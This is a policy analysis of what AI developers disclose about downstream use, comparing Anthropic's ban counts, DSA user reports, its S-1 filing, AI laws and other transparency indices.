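Anthropic's account bans rose almost eightfold between the two periods. A company may ban more accounts because it has more users, because more of them misbehave, because its detection has improved or because the people it bans keep opening new accounts. Anthropic's figures don't separate these causes.

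They also don't separate the bans by reason. Anthropic bans accounts for breaking its usage policy, its consumer or commercial terms, or its rules on which countries it serves. Banning a student who signed up from an unsupported country adds one to the total, as does banning someone who used Claude to plan a fraud.

The total is also not broken down by product. It includes breaches of both consumer and commercial terms, so it should cover chatbot users and businesses that buy API access from Anthropic. It is less clear whether it covers people who use Claude through Amazon or Google, because their accounts are with the cloud company.

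Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) applies well beyond Anthropic's own account holders, to customers of cloud companies and resellers and to the end users of any product that integrates Claude. If the clinic's scheduling tool ran on Claude, the policy would apply to the patient, but the patient has no account to ban, so Anthropic could act only against the software firm. Cutting off that firm would add one to the count of banned accounts, however many clinics lost their scheduling tool. The half-yearly figures also leave out cases where Anthropic throttles or limits an account instead of closing it.

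The appeals are more informative than the bans. Anthropic reversed a much larger share of appealed bans in 2026, which suggests that its enforcement became less accurate as it grew. It may also have become more willing to reverse bans, and some of the reversals were probably of bans from the previous half-year. If 10.6% of all 11.4 million bans were mistaken, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. The true number is probably lower, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, although some innocent users presumably don't appeal either.

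The child-safety figures are narrower in scope. US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children once they know of it, but doesn't require them to look for it. A high number of reports may therefore reflect diligent searching rather than a dangerous product. Anthropic looks for such material on its first-party products. It compares hashes, or digital fingerprints, of uploaded images with those of known material, and uses a classifier to look for images not yet catalogued.

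In the first half of 2026, hash matching led to 12,614 of Anthropic's reports and the classifier led to 2,018. Another 193 concerned other matters such as grooming. These add up to 254 fewer than the published total, and Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. It also counted pieces of content in 2025 but reports in 2026. One report can contain several images, so these figures don't show how much the amount of material rose.

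OpenAI's threat reports, by contrast, are case studies that describe how particular influence operations, scams or hacking groups used ChatGPT before OpenAI closed their accounts. Anthropic publishes similar studies, including one of a cyber espionage campaign that relied on Claude. Readers learn more about misuse from a good case study than from a total of 11.4 million, but the company chooses the cases, and nobody outside knows how typical they are. Google and Microsoft have long published child-safety totals, but these mostly combine many services, which makes it hard to separate a chatbot's figures from those for email or file storage.

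### Why a count of bans cannot measure enforcement

How well a developer enforces its policy depends on how many rule-breakers it catches and how many innocent people it bans along with them:

detection rate = rule-breaking accounts banned ÷ all rule-breaking accounts

error rate = mistaken bans ÷ all bans

Suppose two developers each ban a million accounts, 100,000 of them by mistake. The first had 1.2 million rule-breaking accounts, so it caught 900,000 of them, or 75%. The second had 9 million, so it caught 10%. Both publish the same number of bans. If they also published their total number of accounts, readers could calculate what share was banned, but not how many rule-breakers remain.

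To estimate what share of rule-breaking accounts its systems catch, a developer has to check a random sample of accounts, including those the systems have cleared. If reviewers found 20 rule-breakers among 1,000 accounts and the systems had caught five of them, the detection rate would be about 25%. With only 20 cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 10% to 50%, so the developer would want a larger sample. Facebook has for years published estimates of this general kind, based on samples of what its users see.

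A system like Clio should make such a check practical for chatbot traffic. But the developer may have nothing to sample if it has promised a business customer not to store their requests. The error rate for bans is easier to measure, because the developer only needs to re-examine a random sample of its own bans.

### User numbers under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms, search engines and other intermediaries. It applies to AI products through features that resemble one of these, such as a chatbot's web search. At least every six months, platforms and search engines must publish information on their average monthly users in the EU, and those with 45 million or more can face heavier duties.

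OpenAI therefore publishes a figure for ChatGPT search. It rose from 11.2 million to 41.3 million in the six months to March 2025, according to Search Engine Land. *Searching for Answers* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed 120.4 million in October 2025, and Search Engine Journal reports 159.1 million for the six months to March 2026. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives the latest figure as 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026, equal to roughly two in five people in the EU.

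These are actual totals, which OpenAI's studies of ChatGPT rarely give for any region. But they cover only the search features, so they shouldn't include someone who uses ChatGPT only to draft letters. OpenAI adds that it calculated the average "solely" to comply with the DSA and that nobody should rely on it for other purposes. That may be a legal precaution, but it is also consistent with OpenAI having the records and not calculating such a number until the law required it.

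Anthropic has the same duty and publishes much less. It calculated its average number of European users for the six months to October 2025 and concluded that it was "well below" 45 million, but didn't give the number. Anthropic could have concluded this from a rough estimate rather than a precise count, but it had some estimate of its European users in the same autumn that it told the Index team it could not disclose how many people used its products.

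For some time, it was unclear whether the law's definition of a search engine covered chatbots. ChatGPT writes an answer instead of returning a list of links, but Verfassungsblog argued in February 2026 that the European Commission should treat it as a search engine based on what it does for its users. On 31 August the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. This made it the first AI chatbot to come under the law's heavier duties. DW described it as the first to come under the law, but Anthropic was already reporting on Claude.ai.

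OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. Services of this size must assess the risks they pose to society, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. They must also report their average monthly users in each EU country. Readers should learn more about Europe from these figures than from the ranks in OpenAI's own country data.

The DSA also requires companies to report on moderation. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025 and only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the law. The overview describes Anthropic's methods: specially trained versions of Claude that check for particular kinds of violation during a conversation, hash matching for uploaded images, and blocks on illegal web addresses, which Anthropic directs its outside search provider to apply. The counts are in a separate spreadsheet that follows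 the Commission's template.

Anthropic reasonably complains that this template doesn't always suit a service like Claude.ai. Lawmakers had social networks in mind, where moderators remove posts that other people can see. When a chatbot refuses to answer, there is no post to remove. Even so, the law requires indicators of how accurate a company's automated moderation is and how often it may go wrong, so a company that complies properly has to measure its own mistakes. The voluntary ban counts include no such indicators.

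### What a securities filing adds

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and amended it on 2 November. US law requires this filing before a company sells shares to the public. Investors want to know where a company's revenue comes from and how easily it could stop, so the company has to describe its customers in some detail. Four of the Index's questions are about similar information.

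| Question | Anthropic's answer for the 2025 Index | From the 2026 filing |
|---|---|---|
| Five largest business customers | Cannot disclose | About 25% of revenue together, without names |
| Split between individuals and organisations | Cannot disclose | 79% of revenue from usage fees, 21% from subscriptions |
| Users of its own products | Cannot disclose | About 40 million smaller customers and 11,900 large ones |
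| Use by country | Shares for 30 countries | Nearly two-thirds of 2025 sales in the United States |

The figures in the first three rows come from *Anthropic*, a summary by the investor research firm Sacra, and cover periods to the end of September 2026. The last figure comes from 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌，招股书揭示估值2万亿美元的Anthropic“云计算大厂依赖症* (2026), a report on a confidential draft of the filing.

None of the four matches the Index's question exactly. Some subscribers are companies that buy seats for their staff, and some people who pay by usage are individual programmers. Customers differ from users, since a bank with 10,000 staff on Claude is one customer, while someone on the free plan is a user who pays nothing.

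Revenue is still highly concentrated. According to Sacra, the 11,900 large customers each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months and together provided 74% of revenue. That is an average of about $2.2 million each, compared with roughly $230 for each of the 40 million others. Anyone who wanted to know which organisations depend heavily on Claude would need a list of about 12,000 names, which Anthropic presumably has in its billing records.

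*Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, by 龙, relays a Reuters account of Anthropic's draft filing in which two unnamed customers each provided 12% of revenue in 2025. No single customer provided more than 10% in the first nine months of 2026. American accounting rules require a company to report any customer that provides 10% or more of its revenue, but don't require it to name the customer. The filing therefore doesn't show whether a confidentiality clause kept Anthropic from naming its largest customers for the Index.

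When a company discloses a figure because the law requires it, the figure was obtainable, but the company may never have collected it before. The evidence that Anthropic already had these figures when the Index team asked is better than usual, because the filing covers earlier years. 金融界 reports about $3.8 billion of usage fees and $789 million of subscriptions for 2025, so the invoices behind the split existed while the 2025 Index was under way. Turning them into a percentage would have taken very little work.

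Anthropic could reasonably reply that it didn't want to publish unaudited financial figures for the sake of a ranking. A company can face lawsuits and fines for misleading investors in a filing, so it has to prepare those numbers carefully. That is a good reason to wait, but it doesn't show that Anthropic lacked the information.

Cloud sales better support the developers' side of the argument. According to 龙, the share of Anthropic's revenue that came through Amazon and Google rose from 11% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). About half of Anthropic's revenue therefore comes through the companies that Writer and Amazon described as telling developers little about use.

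Anthropic does know something about these customers, however. It counts the full price of a cloud sale as its own revenue and treats the cloud company's cut as a marketing cost, on the grounds that it sets the prices and is responsible for delivering the service. OpenAI has reportedly told investors that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Whoever is right about the accounting, a company that claims the main role in a sale should at least know how much it sold. Anthropic also warned that disputes with Amazon or Google could delay its cash even where it has a direct contract with the customer, so it evidently knows who the customer is for some cloud sales. But invoices wouldn't show what those customers do with Claude.

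The filing also estimates that customers who broke Anthropic's rules accounted for 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). This is closer to a measure of enforcement than the count of bans. Sacra puts Anthropic's revenue for the period at $33.2 billion, so these customers accounted for between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion.

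This figure has a denominator, unlike the number of bans. It also shows that paying customers break the rules, since throwaway free accounts bring in no revenue. But it includes breaches of commercial terms as well as the usage policy, and Anthropic doesn't identify the customers, so the money could come mostly from dangerous uses or mostly from people reselling access where they shouldn't. The estimate covers revenue that Anthropic recorded before it limited or ended a customer's access, so it leaves out rule-breakers Anthropic hasn't found. EconoTimes notes that Anthropic expanded its detection in August and September, that the estimate may change as it finds more, and that some customers return through replacement accounts.

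Anthropic disclosed the estimate because enforcing its rules could slow its growth, which matters to investors. This focus on investors limits what securities law can bring out. Investors care about how much a developer depends on its customers, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that many customers can leave with little or no notice. The public has more reason to care about how much customers depend on the developer. A hospital chain that spends $90,000 a year on Claude would make no difference to the share price, but its patients might suffer if the service failed.

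The law also affects developers differently. A private company needn't publish a filing like this. Listed companies such as Amazon and Google report by division, so they can report a model's revenue only as part of their cloud business.

### What AI laws ask about use

Laws written for AI developers mostly require them to disclose what a model is for and how they distribute it. These laws generally don't require more disclosure about actual use than a law about selling shares does.

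Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation. This covers the tasks a model is meant for, the kinds of system it can go into, the acceptable use policy, the release date and the methods of distribution. Developers must give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They must also give a similar package to companies that build the model into their own products, so that those companies understand its abilities and limits. The public gets only a summary of the training data and nothing on use. Developers who release a model under a free and open licence can skip both sets of documentation unless the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models.

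The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, includes a form for this documentation. Developers list their distribution channels on the form, which marks which answers go to the AI Office, to national authorities or to companies that build the model into their own products. The Code encourages signatories to consider whether they can publish any of it, but doesn't require publication. For models with systemic risk, signatories also send the AI Office a report on how the model has been used and how they expect people to use it. This seems to be the only place where these rules directly cover actual use, and the full report goes to a regulator. A developer could therefore give the AI Office a detailed account of use and still score zero on the Index.

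The Act also lets the Commission consider the number of registered end users when it decides whether a model has systemic risk. The Commission presumes that a model has a large effect on the European market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A developer near that threshold has good reason to know how many it has, but the Act doesn't require it to tell anyone else.

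California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. A developer that releases a new frontier model must publish its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks. The law doesn't require numbers of users, customers, sectors or bans. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

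Anthropic's response to SB 53 has the same emphasis. Anthropic (2026) says it complies through its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear threats, harmful manipulation, sabotage by AI and loss of control. The framework also covers the protection of model weights and the response to safety incidents. A developer can prepare all of this without finding out which industries use its model.

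California's legislators deliberately kept the scope narrow. They defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. A scheduling tool that delays care for one patient with chest pain falls far below that threshold.

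## What other indices and audits find

Several other groups rate AI developers, but they ask much less about downstream use than the Index team does. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) on how responsibly they develop and release advanced AI. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 AI agents, which are products that carry out tasks with limited human involvement. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what 16 companies had done about promises they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024.

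The table compares what each group asks about the sectors that use a model, the number of people it reaches, the applications that depend on it, and enforcement.

| | Sector | Reach | Applications | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Index, 2025 edition | Only through the largest business customers and government contracts | Users of the developer's own products, and use by country | The top five outside products | Process and statistics |
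| Future of Life Institute | Military only | No question | No question | No separate question, but reviewers see evidence on misuse reports |
| Staufer and colleagues | Types of customer | No question | Advertised uses, and the model behind each product | No question |
| Wang and colleagues | Only which uses the company calls appropriate or inappropriate | No question | No question | No question |

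A newer safety index leaves out all four. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduced the index on 1 December as a measure of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Anyone with access to a model can run tests like these, but someone has to disclose how many hospitals rely on it, because testing can't show that.

### Who uses the models

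The military is the only sector that the Future of Life Institute asks about. The question, which it added in 2026, covers a company's defence work and the related policies, openness and safeguards. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all gradually reversed earlier bans on military use.

The institute also recounts remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a US strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei conceded that he did not know how the military had used the company's system, but maintained that the use did not violate Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision. He could have based that belief on the military's general rules, without knowing anything about the strike. A company in this position has an obvious reason to distance itself from what happened, so his remark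 doesn't prove that he didn't know. But it is quite plausible that a developer never learns what a military customer does with its model, even when that customer is one of its most important.

Staufer and colleagues ask more broadly who uses each agent, and they answer with types of customer, such as individuals, governments or businesses of a certain size or industry. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the entry lists individual users and business customers who write code and build prototypes, which would describe the customers of almost any coding tool.

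Another of their 45 questions, on "usage monitoring and statistics", in practice concerns what customers can see of their own use, so it is less similar to what the Index team asks than its name suggests. For example, according to the Claude Code entry, a user can see how much of the model's working memory a session has filled. Twelve of the 30 agents offer customers no usage monitoring, or only a notice when they reach a limit.

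Staufer and colleagues wanted to include only agents with real influence, so they needed a measure of reach themselves. They accepted an agent if it attracted at least 10,000 searches, if it had 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, or if its developer was worth a billion dollars or belonged to certain industry groups. Claude Code peaked at about 349,000 searches a month. Staufer and colleagues recognise that searches are a weak substitute for user numbers, because business agents attract fewer searches and people may not search by name for an agent built into a larger product. They would presumably have preferred user numbers if developers published comparable ones.

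### Finding applications from the other end

The AI Agent Index offers a way around one gap, because Staufer and colleagues recorded which foundation model each product runs on. They found that nearly all 30 agents rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to automate sales and customer service, supports only OpenAI's models. An outsider can therefore learn that a fault at OpenAI would affect HubSpot's customers, even though OpenAI gave the Index team no list of outside products.

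This approach asks the product's maker, which has to know which model the product calls. The drawback is the number of products. Staufer and colleagues mention a public directory that lists more than 600 agents, and they excluded specialised tools, so the clinic's scheduling tool would not have qualified. Nine of the 30 agents also let customers choose between models from different developers, and a list of supported models doesn't show which one customers use most.

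Companies that make agents may not see everything the agents are used for, either. OpenAI controls both the model and the software around it in ChatGPT Agent, and can see the context in which the agent works. HubSpot, however, gives its customers templates for building their own agents, and Staufer and colleagues think that licensing constraints may leave it with only a partial view of what those agents do. If they are right, asking deployers would reveal which products depend on a model but not always what people do with those products.

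### What companies say a model is for

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. Two of the questions cover whether a company has described the uses it considers appropriate and inappropriate. Every company except Apple had described inappropriate uses, and 12 had described appropriate ones. The four that had not described appropriate uses included OpenAI, which had the highest overall score.

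Such statements help a deployer judge whether a model suits a task, but they don't show how people use the model afterwards. Amazon got its point for inappropriate uses partly by stating that its Nova models are not designed to give medical, legal or financial advice. No question in the audit covers how many people ask Nova for medical advice anyway.

Wang and colleagues also found that seven of the 16 companies reported on risks to society. The evidence they accepted came from testing. Amazon described tests for hate speech, political misinformation and extremism, and Anthropic described tests for discrimination and stereotypes. A company can run all of these tests before it has any customers. The results are some guide to the harm a model might do, but they don't establish whether anyone was harmed.

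The timing of model documentation probably explains much of this. Developers usually publish a model's system card or model card on the day they release the model, so the card can't report how people outside the company have used it. A developer would have to update the card months later or publish the figures elsewhere, as Anthropic and OpenAI do in their usage studies.

Comparisons of model documentation mostly cover capabilities and tests. Free Systems' *Model Cards* condenses the documentation of 28 models from nine developers into trading cards, so that readers can compare the models, assess the safety evidence and spot gaps in reporting. The card for GPT-6 Astra leads with the model's results in mathematics and unfamiliar games.

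Documentation for agents is even sparser. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific system cards for only four of the 30 products, and no published results of internal safety tests for 25. They found no public information in 135 of 240 cases across the eight questions on safety, evaluation and impact.

### Enforcement as a kind of incident reporting

None of the three groups asks how often a developer enforces its usage rules. An evidence sheet from the Future of Life Institute comes closest. It covers publications up to October 2025 and describes how companies report serious incidents and misuse. For Anthropic, it lists the company's published enforcement figures, among other things, and for OpenAI, a series of threat reports that began in February 2024. Google had published a study of how hackers and scammers misuse Gemini. Meta issued regular reports on its social platforms but none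 on its frontier AI models.

For the Chinese developers, the institute describes the law instead of company publications. Rules from 2023 require providers of generative AI in China to remove unlawful content and to report both that content and misuse by users to the authorities. DeepSeek and Alibaba should therefore have some records of misuse, even if they don't publish them. Neither earned a point from the Index team for usage data or impact.

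The Future of Life Institute names OpenAI's threat reports among the company's strengths, while the Index team gave OpenAI no credit for enforcement statistics. The two judgments are compatible, since the reports consist mainly of case studies. But according to the institute's evidence sheet, the reports include some figures, such as the number of accounts banned in particular operations. OpenAI could have offered those figures to the Index team but left the question blank.

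### Grades, points and surveys

The Future of Life Institute asks seven experts to read the evidence and give each company a letter grade in whichever of six areas they know. The experts decide for themselves how much each of the 37 indicators matters, and the institute averages their grades. In July 2026, Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale that runs to 4.3, and Mistral came last with 0.33.

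It is hard to extract a finding about any one topic from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. Military use is one of nine indicators in the area called "current harms", where Anthropic got a B-, and individual reviewers' grades are confidential. The institute says the reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, although it describes defence work at several other companies. Small changes over time are equally hard to interpret. OpenAI scored 2.31 in the December 2025 edition and 2.28 seven months later, but two reviewers left the panel and one joined in between.

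Yes-or-no questions let readers check each scoring decision, but only if the questions are clear. The two scorers in the White House audit agreed on 363 of 480 decisions (75.6%), compared with 89.4% agreement for the 2025 Index. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement in the audit to vague commitments, such as the one to protect children.

Under a points system, a company can also earn credit for having nothing to report. Anthropic automatically got all four points for watermarking because it made no audio or image models. The Index team similarly gave IBM credit for saying it had no usage data. An expert panel can ignore such an answer, which is probably the best argument for using grades instead of points.

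The sources of evidence also differ. Wang and colleagues used only what companies had published. Staufer and colleagues also relied on public material and gave companies four weeks to submit corrections, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. The Future of Life Institute also sends companies a 35-question survey and publishes the answers. Five of nine companies responded in 2026.

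A survey seems the most promising way to find out whether developers lack information or withhold it, because researchers can ask whether a company collects a figure without asking for the figure itself. Companies will sometimes disclose in a survey what they haven't published. Meta and Google DeepMind, for example, disclosed details of their whistleblowing arrangements partly through the institute's survey. But that survey has no section on customers. Nearly half of its questions concern whistleblowing, and the rest cover outside testing, the company's internal use of its own models, and safety practices.

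Companies also choose which exercises to join. In late 2025 Anthropic and xAI answered the institute's survey but did not write a report for the Index, while Meta did the reverse. A company's refusal of one request is therefore weak evidence that it is secretive in general.

Unlike the others, the AI Agent Index rates products. This suits questions about use, because one company's products can reach people in very different ways. The index also uses "none found" when its researchers found no public information, and "none" when they confirmed that something doesn't exist. Neither label covers cases where the developer doesn't know the answer.

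### Companies with conflicting ratings

The Index and the White House audit rank IBM and OpenAI in opposite order. IBM scored 95 in the 2025 Index and OpenAI scored 35, while in the audit OpenAI scored 83% and IBM 53%. IBM was already ahead in the Index's 2024 edition, which came out seven months before the audit's cut-off, so the difference in dates doesn't explain the reversal.

The two teams mostly measured different things. OpenAI's lead in the audit is nine points, and it comes from four commitments:

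| Commitment | OpenAI | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sharing information with governments and other companies | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Protecting model weights | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

The order reverses on public reporting, the commitment closest to what the Index team measures, where Wang and colleagues gave IBM six of seven points and OpenAI five. The audit and the Index therefore broadly agree that IBM publishes more about its models, though the gap is much smaller in the audit.

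The two ratings also disagree about Meta and xAI, which is harder to explain because both are meant to measure openness. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave xAI a C for information sharing and Meta a D-, while Meta had 31 points in the Index and xAI had 14. Half of the institute's ten indicators for information sharing concern joining or endorsing something, including its own survey, which xAI had answered and Meta had not. By July 2026 Meta had answered the survey and xAI had stopped answering it, and Meta had a D+ to xAI's D. Other evidence changed too, so the survey may explain only part of the reversal. Still, the institute's grade measures something closer to cooperation than to publishing facts about a model.

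The label "information sharing" could also mislead readers about Anthropic, which got an A- in that category in December 2025 and a B+ in July 2026. Those grades reflect practices such as publishing its system prompts, the standing instructions it gives its models, and aren't evidence of whether Anthropic discloses its customers.

### Why most indices miss the gap

Other ratings hardly cover downstream use, so they neither confirm nor contradict the Index's low scores on it. The closest to a second test is Staufer and colleagues' question about who uses each agent. They found missing information mostly in other areas, such as safety and how agents behave on the web. Developers seem willing to name the kinds of customer they serve, which is also good advertising. This fits their usage studies, in which they publish categories much more readily than totals.

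Each group has a reason for focusing on something other than downstream use. Wang and colleagues could score only what the White House had asked companies to promise. The Future of Life Institute cares most about catastrophic risks, and it chose indicators for which meaningful evidence exists and companies visibly differ. Those criteria are sensible for a panel that has to give grades, but they make it less likely to cover topics on which nearly every company is silent. If no developer publishes the number of hospitals that use its model, reviewers have nothing to compare, and no company gets a lower grade for the omission.

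In 2023, the Index team scored companies on what they disclosed about market sectors and affected individuals, and gave every company zero. No fully separate team has repeated this assessment. Even the White House audit used the Index's method and shares two authors with it, Klyman and Bommasani.
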